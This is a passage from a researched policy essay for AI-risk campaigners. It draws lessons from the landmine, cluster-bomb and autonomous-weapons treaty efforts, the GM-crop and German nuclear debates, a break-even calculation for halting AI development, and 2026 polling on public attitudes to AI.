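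The countries that wanted a ban wrote the text themselves, under rules that allowed a two-thirds vote. The United States asked for an exception for Korea and withdrew when the others refused. 122 countries signed the treaty fourteen months after Axworthy's invitation. Norway led a similar process on cluster bombs after the CCW failed to act, and 94 countries signed the resulting treaty in 2008.

The United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty, but the landmine ban still influenced countries outside it. The United States almost stopped using mines, the legal trade in them almost ended, and by the early 2010s the number of people killed or injured by mines each year had fallen below 4,000. Support for the ban has been weaker where governments fear invasion. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states left the treaty after Russia attacked Ukraine.

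### Ten years in Geneva, then New York

By 2021, after seven years of CCW talks on autonomous weapons, most of the governments that spoke wanted to negotiate binding rules. Russia, the United States and a few others did not, so the talks continued without moving to negotiations.

Supporters then turned to the UN General Assembly, which decides by majority. In November 2023 its disarmament committee voted 164 to 5 for a resolution on autonomous weapons. Similar resolutions passed 161 to 3 in 2024 and 156 to 5 in 2025, and in 2026 Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* reported another large majority. Support had little room to grow after the first vote. The most important change was that the United States, which voted for the 2023 resolution, voted against the one in 2025.

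These resolutions asked for reports and informal meetings and did not open treaty negotiations, so a vote in favour was not necessarily a vote for a treaty. The campaign counts 130 countries in favour of a binding agreement (Edwards, 2026, *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*), so at least 33 of the 163 had not backed one. Britain, Japan and South Korea all voted for the 2023 resolution, but EU diplomats told Politico that all three resisted binding rules in November 2026.

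The campaign also had powerful supporters. In October 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) asked governments to finish negotiating a treaty by 2026. The Brussels Times' *UN and ICRC issue an urgent appeal on autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that they repeated the appeal in August 2026 and warned that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line". By then governments could no longer meet the deadline. NPR's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) describes 2026 as the deadline for starting negotiations, whereas the two leaders had originally asked governments to finish them by then.

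### How the November 2026 conference ended

The CCW's 128 members met in Geneva on 16 November 2026 for the review conference they hold every five years. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. Stop Killer Robots announced midweek that *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. However, JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) describes the 98 as "supporting or open to" negotiating one.

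On the first day Russia objected to the agenda, and the United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* that Russia also kept out observers, including the European Union. The other countries carried on informally to get round Russia's veto.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) traces how the wording of the text changed. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but the account is unusually detailed. By Friday night the supporters had given up "protocol", which would have been binding, for "instrument", which might not be. Under the draft at about two in the morning, governments would still "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia objected to both phrases. By half past three the prohibitions had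 gone and "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and an hour later there was a deal.

A group of government experts will work on this instrument in 2027 and 2028, again by consensus, and governments will decide afterwards whether it should be binding. The Swiss chairman called this a "significant step forward". The ICRC (2026) said it regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate.

The supporters had 98 countries on their side and Russia had only a handful, but the supporters made nearly all the concessions. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that they feared leaving empty-handed. Russia was content to leave without an agreement. Axworthy's invitation had weakened the opponents of a landmine ban, because they could no longer prevent a treaty by blocking the CCW.

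Some campaigners now want to follow that example. In the Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026), the institute's chair, Max Tegmark, urged governments to take the issue "to an assembly where their voices will be heard", which presumably means the General Assembly. Løvold also thinks governments will have to go elsewhere. Neither names a government willing to lead as Canada and Norway did. The campaign will also lose its most prominent ally when Guterres leaves office at the end of December.

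### What the campaign changed

Article 36 began using the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013, and it became the usual way to discuss the subject. The phrase is clever because hardly anyone would argue against meaningful control, but it leaves open how much control is enough. An officer who studies a target for an hour before approving it has meaningful control, and one who approves a computer's suggestion after a few seconds probably does not, but the cases in between are unclear. The Pentagon preferred its own wording, "appropriate levels of human judgment", which is even looser.

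The campaign has also made autonomous weapons a regular subject of diplomacy and won over most of Latin America, much of Africa and several European governments. It has not won over the main military powers or slowed their work on these weapons. In October 2026, a month before the conference, the Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command.

### Autonomous weapons in recent wars

A UN panel reported in 2021 that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones, which can attack without a link to an operator, had hunted down retreating fighters in Libya the year before. It did not establish that the drones chose their own targets or that they killed anyone. In Ukraine, both sides have used drones that lock on to a target the pilot has chosen and fly the last stretch alone, even if jamming cuts the radio link. Israeli officers told journalists that a system called Lavender had marked thousands of men in Gaza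 as suspected militants, and that they sometimes spent about 20 seconds checking each one before a strike. The Israeli army disputed this description. Lavender would not count as an autonomous weapon under most definitions, because a person approved each attack.

*UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) lists Ukraine, Palestine, Lebanon, Iran and civil wars in Africa as places where armies are deploying autonomous weapons, "particularly drones". This description risks confusing autonomous weapons with ordinary drones, which a person flies. NPR is more cautious, reporting that activists say drones able to strike independently have appeared in a few instances but are not yet widely used. Tegmark's statement that such weapons "are killing innocent civilians" goes further than this evidence, so a campaigner who repeats it should be ready to name a case.

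### Why is there no treaty?

One explanation is that the campaign had no victims to show. Landmine survivors met diplomats at conferences, and Princess Diana walked through an Angolan minefield in front of cameras. Campaigners against autonomous weapons had to rely on arguments and a film, *Slaughterbots*. The weapons may have killed people by now, but victims are hard to identify because when a drone hits a house, the family cannot tell whether a person or a computer picked the target.

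The weapons are also hard to define. Warships have long carried guns that automatically shoot down incoming missiles, and few people want to ban those. Many supporters of a treaty therefore want to ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, would ban those that target people and those that humans cannot adequately understand, predict or control. The second category could cover any weapon run by a frontier model. But definition cannot be the main obstacle. Nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons in September 2026, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), but 11 weeks later they still could not agree to negotiate.

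Military advantage explains more. The countries that resisted binding rules in November included the United States, Russia, Israel, Turkey and South Korea, all of which make advanced drones or other robotic weapons. The war in Ukraine has also made autonomy more valuable than it was in 2013, because a drone that can finish its attack without a radio link is much harder to jam. These governments also have arguments of principle. Russia says the existing laws of war already cover autonomous weapons, and some supporters of the technology think a machine that never panics or seeks revenge could kill fewer civilians than a soldier.

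Finally, campaigners blame the choice of forum. Earlier bans help to separate its effect from the others.

| Weapon | Visible victims | Value to major armies | How governments decided | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blinding lasers | Hardly any | Low | Consensus, in the CCW | Ban in 1995, later joined by the United States, Russia and China |
| Landmines | Thousands a year | Fairly high | Majority, after the CCW fell short | Ban in 1997 without those three |
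| Cluster bombs | Many, notably in Laos and Lebanon | High | By supporters, after the CCW fell short | Ban in 2008 without those three |
| Nuclear weapons | Survivors of Hiroshima, Nagasaki and tests | Very high | Majority, in the General Assembly | Ban in 2017 without any nuclear power |
| Autonomous weapons | Few confirmed | High and rising | Consensus, in the CCW | No treaty |

Governments banned blinding lasers in the CCW before armies had used them much, which makes it harder to blame the lack of victims or the consensus rule for the failure to ban killer robots. But armies gave up little, because lasers for aiming and measuring distance stayed legal, and officers did not want their own soldiers blinded.

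Five cases cannot prove much, but they suggest that major powers decide whether to give up a weapon based on its value, and that whether other states can have a treaty without them depends on the forum. If that is right, the campaign could probably have had a treaty years ago by leaving the CCW, though without Russia and the United States. The governments that stayed in Geneva hoped for something better than such a treaty, but so far they have got less.

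### Which forum would suit frontier AI?

A treaty on frontier AI that left out the United States and China would achieve much less than the landmine ban did. Mines mostly hurt people in the country where they are laid, so Cambodia could save lives by clearing its own, whatever the United States did. A country's promise not to build superintelligence doesn't protect its people if another country builds it. AI campaigners who copy the Ottawa process could end up with 130 signatures from governments that were never going to train a frontier model.

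Some of those governments do matter, however, because advanced chips depend on Dutch machines, Japanese materials and Korean memory. A treaty that committed all three countries to withhold these from anyone breaking its limits would have some force. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's most advanced chips, is not a member of the UN and could not vote in the General Assembly, but organisers could invite it separately if they ran the talks themselves.

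The 1996 ban on all nuclear tests shows how to combine the two kinds of forum. Governments, including the nuclear powers, negotiated it by consensus in Geneva until India blocked the finished text. Australia then took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3. The United States, Russia and China signed. The treaty has never entered into force, because 44 named countries must ratify it first and several have not. Even so, only North Korea has carried out a confirmed nuclear explosion since 1998. Negotiations on an AI treaty could likewise start with the countries that build frontier models, and the text could go to a General Assembly vote if a single country outside that group blocked it. It would be wise not to require every country on such a long list to ratify the treaty before it takes effect.

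A preemptive ban works only if the United States and China want a deal. The campaign against killer robots has struggled because neither has much reason to give up a weapon it expects to control. If officials accepted that nobody would control a superintelligence, they would see it as a threat to their own side, as blinding lasers were to the armies that might have used them. Even strong arguments about harm to civilians have not changed the military powers' position on drones.

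Talks can also take too long. The CCW's members spent 12 years discussing autonomous weapons, and during that time the weapons became more useful and their makers more influential. Frontier AI changes far more in a year than drones did. Before asking friendly governments to enter a consensus forum, AI campaigners should ask them to set a deadline and agree where to move the talks if they miss it. A host for the second set of talks should be found before the first begins, while a threat to leave can still influence the text.

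## Counting the cost of a victory: GM crops and nuclear power

A winning campaign can be wrong. The GM foods that European supermarkets dropped were probably safe to eat, and when Germany closed its nuclear plants, the coal that partly replaced them probably killed more people than the reactors would have. Both victories have largely lasted anyway. A halt to AI could also outlast the reasons for it, so campaigners need some idea of what people would lose if the danger turned out to be small.

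### What scientists think of GM food

The National Academies' *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2016), a review by the American government's main scientific advisers, found no substantiated evidence that the GM crops on sale were riskier to human health than conventionally bred ones. According to Agri-Pulse's *NAS study backs safety of GMO foods* (2016), a panel of 20 scientists reviewed animal studies and allergy tests. The panel also compared health records from North America, where people had eaten GM food for two decades, with those from Europe, where they mostly had not, and saw no sign of extra harm. That comparison is crude, because Americans and Europeans differ in many other ways, and the panel acknowledged that subtle or long-term effects are hard to detect.

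The World Health Organization, the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) and the European Commission have all reached similar conclusions about approved GM foods. But about 300 scientists and other academics signed a statement in 2015 denying that any consensus existed, partly because each GM plant is different. The official bodies also want regulators to test each plant, so their conclusions apply only to approved foods.

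The public is much less convinced than scientists that GM food is safe. In Pew Research Center surveys in 2014, 88 percent of AAAS scientists said it was safe to eat, compared with 37 percent of American adults. Across 20 countries Pew surveyed in 2019 and 2020, a median of 13 percent thought it safe and 48 percent unsafe.

The activists of 1998 did not have all this evidence. The transatlantic comparison was possible only because people had eaten the food for 20 years on one continent and refused it on the other. The activists' early caution is therefore easier to defend than the opposition of groups that kept making the same health claims after the evidence came in.

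### Objections that safety does not answer

Some complaints about GM crops have little to do with food safety. *Malaysian farmers, environmental groups call for rejection of GMO rice trial* (Ng, 2026) reports that 61 organisations oppose a field trial of rice that tolerates the weedkiller glyphosate. They mainly fear that its genes will spread to ordinary and wild rice, and they say Malaysian law does too little to compensate farmers for contaminated crops. In many places, farmers have also sprayed so much glyphosate on herbicide-tolerant crops that some weeds evolved resistance to it.

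Corporate control of seed is another common objection. In Davao Today's *MASIPAG flags biosafety concerns over approval of iron-zinc enriched rice* (2026), an officer of Masipag, a Filipino network of farmers and scientists, warned that company-owned seeds could trap small farmers in debt. Masipag also thinks malnutrition comes from poverty and low wages, which no seed will fix. But the rice it was criticising came from two public research institutes, so the objection to corporate control fits Monsanto's soya better.

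A member of the National Academies panel said there was "no justification for labeling" GM products on food safety grounds, according to HealthyWomen's *Genetically Modified Crops Are Safe, Analysis Finds*. Shoppers may still want a label for other reasons, just as they may want to know whether eggs are free-range.

Complaints about AI also mix safety with corporate control. Proof that a frontier model was safe would not satisfy someone who objects to a handful of companies controlling it. A campaign that makes both arguments should keep them separate, or people will suspect that no evidence about safety could change its position.

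### The estimated cost of delaying Golden Rice

The most famous charge against the anti-GM movement concerns Golden Rice. Rice plants make beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A, in their leaves but not in the grain. In 1999 European scientists made a prototype with added genes that restart production in the grain and turn it yellow. *Multiplying the efficiency and impact of biofortification through metabolic engineering* estimates that 100 grams of a recent version, uncooked, could supply 30 to 40 percent of the vitamin A a child needs each day. A lack of vitamin A blinds an estimated 250,000 to 500,000 children a year, and more than half of them die within a year of losing their sight.

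Greenpeace and others opposed Golden Rice as an industry ploy to open poor countries to GM crops. In *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition*, Wesseler and Zilberman (2014) estimated how many years of healthy life India lost to the delay. They used an earlier study, which found that India lost 2.3 million such years annually to vitamin A deficiency. In that study's pessimistic scenario, Golden Rice would save about 204,000 of them. If the rice could have gone on sale in 2002, a ten-year delay meant losing about 2 million healthy life years, or 1.4 million after discounting later years by 3 percent annually. The death of one small child accounts for decades of lost healthy life, so the estimate does not mean that activists killed 1.4 million Indians.

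Wesseler and Zilberman then asked how much harm the Indian government must have feared from the rice for waiting to make sense. If each healthy year is valued at a modest $500, the rice was worth $2.76 billion after costs. Approving it at once would bring that sum minus the feared harm. They assumed that the government expected to wait about ten years to learn whether its fears were justified, and that there was a 50 percent chance that the fears would prove unfounded. Waiting would therefore bring only half of the $2.76 billion, and the delay reduced that half by another 23 percent, to $1.07 billion. Waiting made sense only if the feared harm was greater than the difference between $2.76 billion and $1.07 billion, about $1.7 billion, or $199 million a year over a decade.

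The $199 million is the smallest perceived cost that could explain the government's behaviour, though it is often mistaken for money that India lost. We can learn something about the opposition from this figure only if the government had a usable rice variety to approve.

### Did activists or plant breeders cause the delay?

Stone and Glover (2016), in *Disembedding grain*, argue that there was no usable Golden Rice. The first seeds, which reached the International Rice Research Institute in the Philippines in January 2001, were of a type commonly grown in the United States, so breeders had to cross the new genes into varieties that suited Asian fields. More than 14 years later, their best lines still yielded less than the same rice without the new genes. Meanwhile, the Philippines cut vitamin A deficiency among children from 40.1 percent in 2003 to 15.2 percent in 2008, using supplements,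 fortified food and nutrition education.

Indian breeders also had trouble when they bred Golden Rice into Swarna, a popular local variety. Bollinedi, Gopala Krishnan and colleagues (2017) report in *Molecular and Functional Characterization of GR2-R1 Event Based Backcross Derived Lines* that the plants were dwarfs with pale leaves and drastically lower yields, probably because the added DNA had landed in the middle of one of the plant's own genes.

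Wesseler and Zilberman (2016), in *Golden Rice*, reply that regulation slowed the breeding itself. Each time scientists insert genes into a plant, the genes land in a different place. Regulators approve one insertion at a time, and approval costs so much that developers tend to choose one early and breed everything from it. If approval had cost less, breeders could have tested many insertions in parallel and dropped the bad ones. They add that they chose India because its vitamin A deficiency was likely to last longer than the Philippines'.

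The Swarna plants give both sides some support. The breeding problem was real, but a team with more insertions to choose from might have got past it sooner. Nobody has shown how many years looser rules would have saved, or how far activists were responsible for the rules. The 1.4 million figure is therefore best read as India's loss from not having a good Golden Rice in 2002, and the protesters are responsible for only an unknown part of that loss.

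Activists had a much clearer role in what happened after the Philippines issued a permit for commercial growing in July 2021. Masipag and Greenpeace Southeast Asia went to court the following year, and on 17 April 2024 the Court of Appeals revoked the permit, along with one for an insect-resistant aubergine. Bautista wrote in the Philippine Daily Inquirer that the court cited a lack of "full scientific certainty" about the crops' impact. No new crop could meet that standard if courts took it literally. In August the court revised its ruling but kept the order against both crops, and the government's rice institute asked the Supreme Court to overturn it. Manila Bulletin's *Philippines' genetically engineered crops development in limbo* (2025) reported that the Supreme Court was still reviewing the case that December and that the projects to distribute the crops had stopped.

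Even so, the ban may not have harmed many children. After interviewing more than 115 Filipino rice farmers, Stone and Glover doubted that many would plant Golden Rice without payment. Many of the families most at risk had no rice land, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *No clear path for Golden Rice to reach consumers*. Despite the ruling, the government approved the GM iron and zinc rice that Masipag opposes in April 2026, according to ISAAA's *The Future of Food and Law II* (2026).

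### Zambia and other African cases

In 2002 drought left more than 2 million Zambians short of food, and the United States offered maize that included GM varieties. President Levy Mwanawasa refused it and called it poison. Neighbouring countries accepted such maize once it was milled, so that farmers could not plant it, but Zambia refused even milled maize. The World Food Programme had to remove maize from the country and find replacements. Zambia's government worried about health, because poor Zambians eat maize at almost every meal, and about losing exports to Europe if GM plants spread. European activists had helped to create both worries, though it would be wrong to blame them for the whole decision. Other food arrived, and there is no reliable count of how many people died because of the refusal.

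In 2017 Justus Wesseler and three colleagues estimated how many lives faster approval of GM crops could have saved elsewhere in Africa. They calculated how much extra food each crop would have produced and how many deaths from malnutrition that food might have prevented. By their figures, Kenya could have saved between 440 and 4,000 lives by adopting GM maize in 2006, and Uganda between 500 and 5,500 over a decade by growing a disease-resistant banana. The ranges are wide because nobody knows how many farmers would have planted the crops or how much of the food would have reached hungry children.

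### Germany's nuclear phase-out

After the Fukushima accident, Germany closed eight of its 17 reactors almost at once and the last three in April 2023. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha used hourly data from power plants to train a model that predicted which plants would have run if the reactors had stayed open. They found that coal plants and imported electricity had replaced most of the lost nuclear power. In a working paper, they estimated that the extra air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year and that the total cost was about $12 billion a year. The published version put the cost lower, at €3 billion to €8 billion, still far more than they thought the reduced risk of an accident was worth.

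If Harrison is also right that protest made the phase-out 10 to 30 percentage points more likely, protest was responsible for an expected 110 to 330 deaths a year. This estimate is rough, but campaigners who want credit for a share of a policy's benefits should accept responsibility for the same share of its harms.

Most of the deaths came from Germany closing its reactors before its coal plants, so the anti-nuclear movement might have avoided them by asking what would replace the reactors. Defenders of the phase-out point out that the movement also fought for wind and solar power, and that German subsidies helped make solar panels cheap everywhere. The estimate leaves this out, but Germany could have built the same solar panels and closed its coal plants first.

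AI campaigners can ask the same question. If a halt covers only the most careful companies, their customers may switch to less careful ones.

### How AI experts disagree

AI researchers are much more divided about catastrophe than biologists are about GM food. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, between 38 and 51 percent of researchers, depending on how the question was worded, gave at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Some of the field's most eminent people dismiss the idea altogether.

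A forecasting tournament in 2022 suggests that discussion alone will not settle how likely AI is to cause human extinction. The median estimate for extinction by 2100 was 3 percent among AI specialists and 0.38 percent among "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events. The two groups debated for months, but their estimates hardly moved closer.

Scientists assessing GM food could study a product that hundreds of millions of people had already eaten. The worst fears about AI concern systems that do not exist yet, so the behaviour of today's chatbots is only weak evidence for or against them. Governments may have to decide before the experts agree. They could block something safe, as most scientists think Europe did with GM food, or allow something dangerous, as the British government did with beef.

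### A break-even calculation

Suppose a halt causes harm C and has a probability p of preventing harm H, measured in the same units. On average it prevents p × H, so it prevents more harm than it causes when p is greater than C ÷ H. In the example below, harm is measured in lives, which leaves out money, jobs and freedom, and all the figures are invented.

Suppose more advanced AI would save 500,000 lives a year through better medicine, and a two-year halt would delay this by two years. C is then 1 million lives. If the feared catastrophe would kill 100 million people, the halt is expected to save more lives than it loses when p is above 1 percent.

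Here p is the amount by which the halt reduces the chance of a catastrophe, not the chance itself. If the catastrophe has a 5 percent chance of happening, a halt that removes a tenth of that chance has a p of 0.5 percent and is not worthwhile, but one that removes half of it has a p of 2.5 percent and is worthwhile.

| Assumptions | C (lives) | H (lives) | Halt pays if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
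| Starting example | 1 million | 100 million | 1 percent |
| AI would save ten times as many lives | 10 million | 100 million | 10 percent |
| The halt lasts 20 years | 10 million | 100 million | 10 percent |
| The catastrophe kills everyone | 1 million | 8 billion | 0.0125 percent |
| AI would save ten times as many lives, and the worst accident kills 1 million | 10 million | 1 million | Never pays |

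Two readers could agree on all the arithmetic and still reach opposite conclusions, because someone who expects AI to be a normal technology will find the last row the most realistic, while someone who fears extinction will choose the row above it.

The forecasters' disagreement can also change whether a halt is worthwhile. In the extinction row, if a two-year halt would remove only a hundredth of the danger, the specialists' estimate of 3 percent makes p 0.03 percent, and the halt is worthwhile. It is not worthwhile on the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38 percent, which makes p 0.0038 percent. If the halt would remove a tenth of the danger, it is worthwhile on either estimate. How well a halt would work therefore matters as much as how likely the catastrophe is, though people argue about it far less.

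A large enough H seems to justify almost any halt. Pascal's wager has the same problem. Pascal argued that even a small chance of eternal reward makes it rational to live as if God exists. A well-known reply is that a different, jealous god might punish anyone who lived that way. Wesseler and Zilberman use this reply against the strongest versions of the precautionary principle.

A halt to AI could also increase the danger, for example by letting a reckless government take the lead or by delaying an AI that would have stopped a pandemic. p is then the danger the halt removes minus the danger it adds, so it may be negative. When H is everyone alive, the lost medicines hardly affect the result, which depends mostly on whether a halt makes catastrophe more or less likely.

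### Time limits and exit conditions

A time limit caps C. In the example, extending the halt from two years to 20 raised the break-even probability tenfold. But if companies resume exactly where they stopped, a short halt may only postpone the catastrophe, in which case p is close to zero. So a two-year halt needs a plan for what researchers will find out in that time.

An exit condition ends a halt once someone has answered the question that prompted it. Waiting is easier to justify when an answer is expected soon, because people give up less in the meantime. In Wesseler and Zilberman's model, a feared harm of about $1.5 billion would have been enough to justify waiting if the Indian government had expected an answer in two years instead of ten. If it had expected to wait a century, the harm would have had to be about $2.4 billion. The model also implies that opponents gain most by raising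 new doubts just before a decision, which is harder to do if everyone has already agreed what would count as an answer.

If researchers can learn to control powerful AI models only by building them, as Amodei argued about the weak models of 2023, a halt could prevent anyone from meeting the condition for ending it. The halt would then have to allow supervised research.

The condition for ending a halt also has to be achievable. Requiring "full scientific certainty" would make almost any halt permanent. The labelling rules that the five European governments demanded were achievable, but they had nothing to do with whether the food was safe. A better condition for AI might be that independent testers find nearly all the faults deliberately hidden in a set of models. People would argue about the pass mark, but they could see whether the testers had reached it.

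Finally, someone has to decide what happens if governments cannot agree whether the condition has been met. If the halt expires unless they vote to renew it, its supporters have to win the argument again, whereas if it continues until they vote to lift it, the companies have to win the argument. People who think a mistaken halt would be the worse error should prefer automatic expiry, and people who fear extinction should prefer a halt that continues until it is lifted.

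## Campaigning against a product people use and like

More than a billion people use AI chatbots, and many of them would feel they had lost something if AI development stopped. Climate campaigners constantly face the same problem. Opponents of GM food hardly faced it, and opponents of nuclear tests did not face it at all, because people did not use hydrogen bombs in their daily lives.

### Why Europeans accepted GM insulin

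Genetically modified bacteria have produced insulin for people with diabetes since 1982, and Europe never had a mass movement against that insulin. In the Eurobarometer surveys of 1996 and 1999, clear majorities supported using genetic engineering to make medicines, while support for GM food fell. In 2005 about half of Europeans wanted to encourage gene therapy, which alters a patient's own genes, compared with 27 percent for GM food.

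The most obvious reason GM insulin met less opposition than GM soya is that insulin keeps people with diabetes alive, while the soya did not benefit the people eating it. GM crops can also spread their pollen, while the bacteria that make insulin stay in a sealed tank. Patients know what they are injecting, but the first GM soya was sold to shoppers without a label. Greenpeace opposed releasing GM organisms into the environment but accepted that the science could provide new medical tools.

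In the 2005 survey, more than half of respondents said they would buy GM food if it were healthier, but only about a third said they would if it were cheaper. These answers may understate the appeal of a low price, since the cheap GM tomato purée sold well in British supermarkets before public opinion turned against GM food.

AI is more like insulin to people who chose a chatbot and rely on it, and more like the soya to people whose phone or search engine has added AI features they never asked for. King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* reports that 42 percent of 2,055 British adults deliberately limit how much AI they use, including some who like it. A campaign for the right to switch AI off would have these people's sympathy, though it wouldn't slow frontier AI much.

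### Hypocrisy and personal cost

Almost everyone in a rich country burns fossil fuels, so climate campaigners are often called hypocrites, and the accusation does some damage. In experiments by Shahzeen Attari, David Krantz and Elke Weber, Americans who read that a climate expert had a large carbon footprint found the expert's advice less credible and were less willing to save energy themselves. A later study by the same researchers found that such readers also became less supportive of the policies the expert recommended. Experts who had since cut their footprint regained much of their credibility.

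AI activists can expect someone to ask whether they used ChatGPT to write their leaflets. Those who want to stop only the development of more powerful models can reply that using today's models doesn't contradict their demand. Those who want to get rid of AI altogether can't say this, so they should probably write their leaflets without it.

Cost has been a bigger obstacle for climate campaigners than hypocrisy. In a 2018 American poll, 57 percent were willing to pay $1 a month to fight climate change, but fewer than a third would pay $10. That November, drivers in France began the yellow vest protests against a planned rise in fuel tax, and the government dropped the rise within weeks. A survey of more than 40,000 people in 20 countries found that support for a climate policy depended heavily on whether people thought it would work, be fair to the poor, and leave their own household worse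 off.

It should be easier to win support for a pause in training new models than for a fuel tax, because a pause would not immediately cost households money. People would lose improvements they had not yet seen, perhaps including new medicines. That loss may be larger than the cost of a fuel tax, but voters are less likely to notice it.

### What people think of AI in 2026

Americans have complained about the pace of AI while using more of it. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* found that in February 2026, 63 percent said AI was advancing too quickly, 19 percent said the pace was about right and 2 percent said it was too slow. YouGov's *More expect artificial intelligence (AI) to affect economy negatively than positively* (2026) reported similar majorities among Democrats (71 percent), Republicans (66 percent) and independents (59 percent).

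Many people who worry about AI also like using it. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) describes an October 2025 poll in which 53 percent of Americans thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity. In the same poll, 85 percent of those who had used a chatbot found it at least somewhat helpful. In a British survey, *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026), 77 percent were enthusiastic about the possible benefits of chatbots and 70 percent were worried about the risks, so at least 47 percent were both enthusiastic and worried. A campaign that treats users as opponents will therefore insult many potential supporters.

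### Do heavy users worry less?

Heavy users of AI are less negative about it than other people, but more of them are negative than positive. In an American poll of early 2026, 34 percent of heavy users viewed AI negatively and 23 percent positively, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI W38 Topline*. Light users were about as negative (47 percent) as people who did not use AI (46 percent). This pattern may not mean that using AI makes people like it, since people who already like it will use it more.

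Young adults tend to use chatbots more than older people do, yet 53 percent of those aged 18 to 29 took a negative view, compared with 32 percent of those over 65. The public also hasn't grown fonder of AI as it has spread. Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* reports that the share of Americans more excited than concerned fell from 18 percent in 2021 to 9 percent in June 2026. The share more concerned than excited was 52 percent, the same as in 2023.

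Some heavy AI users could be good recruits. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, used surveys of about 10,000 people in the United States and four European countries to identify groups that activists might reach. One group, the "Tech-Positive Urbanites", uses AI avidly and trusts it more than most people do. Its members are also twice as likely as average to think AI could soon do almost everything in their job, and they protest far more often than other people.

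### Does worry turn into votes?

There is little sign so far that concern about AI affects how people vote. People surveyed by Trippenbach and colleagues in June 2025 ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. A year later, 74 percent of likely American voters expected AI to become a more important political issue, according to the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). But people who expect an issue to matter to voters may not intend to vote on it themselves. *UK Compass*, a report based on focus groups and a survey of 2,774 British adults, says that views on AI increasingly shape how people vote. But a survey about AI is a poor way to measure its effect on voting, because it reminds people of AI before they answer.

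People who fear extinction from AI have not turned out in large numbers either. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* put the number who had committed to a planned march on Washington at a little over 1,000. For comparison, if 53 percent of American adults think AI is likely to destroy humanity, that is well over 100 million people.

### Which harms move people to act

Social Change Lab ran a preregistered trial in March 2026 to find out which fears about AI lead people to act, according to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay by a technology entrepreneur. The trial randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms from AI and then measured their willingness to act. Environmental harms scored 100 on the resulting index, and human extinction scored lowest, at 14. More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation.

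Trippenbach and colleagues wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes, and tested them on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Each person saw 15 random sets of four messages and chose the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Those about weapons of mass destruction came in the middle, and those about inequality, mental health and extinction did worse.

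| Harm | Social Change Lab, Britain (index) | Trippenbach and colleagues, United States |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental damage | 100 | Not tested |
| Job losses | 58 | Highest of six |
| Damage to relationships | 38 | Not tested separately |
| Harm to children | Not tested separately | Second |
| Human extinction | 14 | Lowest of six |

The two studies had similar findings about extinction, despite using very different methods. Their findings about jobs were less consistent. People in the American focus groups cared deeply about their jobs but thought retraining was their own responsibility, which may explain the difference. A message can therefore do better than others in a test without leading people to write to a politician.

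The British index probably measures each harm against the top one, so a score of 14 does not mean that 14 percent of people acted, or that the extinction message had no effect. Social Change Lab planned eight groups of participants in its funding proposal on Manifund, a site where donors support research projects. If the final trial kept eight groups, each had only about 430 people, which is enough to separate the top of the ranking from the bottom but perhaps not neighbours in the middle. Social Change Lab also warned in the proposal that a message that works in a survey may fail in the real world. The American test compared messages only with one another, so it cannot show whether any of them would move people more than no message at all. It also used only three messages per theme, so one odd line about AI as a therapist lowered the result for the whole mental health theme.

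In the British trial, anger was the only emotion that predicted action. People were also more likely to act if the harm was happening now and if they were concerned for others. In a survey of 10,160 Norwegians, anger at human behaviour over climate change went with more activism and slightly more support for climate policies, according to PsyPost's *How does climate-related anger influence public engagement?*. Neither finding proves that making people angry makes them act, because people who are already active may be angrier. The extinction that PauseAI fears would probably provoke less anger than a company that drains people's reservoir, because nobody has caused it yet.

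### When extinction messages work

An extinction message can still change minds about policy. *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* describes an experiment that tested different messages about AI on 1,200 Americans. A frightening message raised their sense of danger the most and most clearly increased support for a six-month pause. A hopeful message increased support for regulation more, apparently because it persuaded people that regulation could work. In experiments on 10,800 people in Britain and the United States, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that reading about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. Activists who care about bias or surveillance have often feared that it would reduce concern about those harms.

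The most enthusiastic response came from a Harvard talk in March 2026 by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median respondent afterwards put the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment from unimpeded AI development at 70 percent. But only 89 people completed the surveys both before and after the talk, and all of them had chosen to attend.

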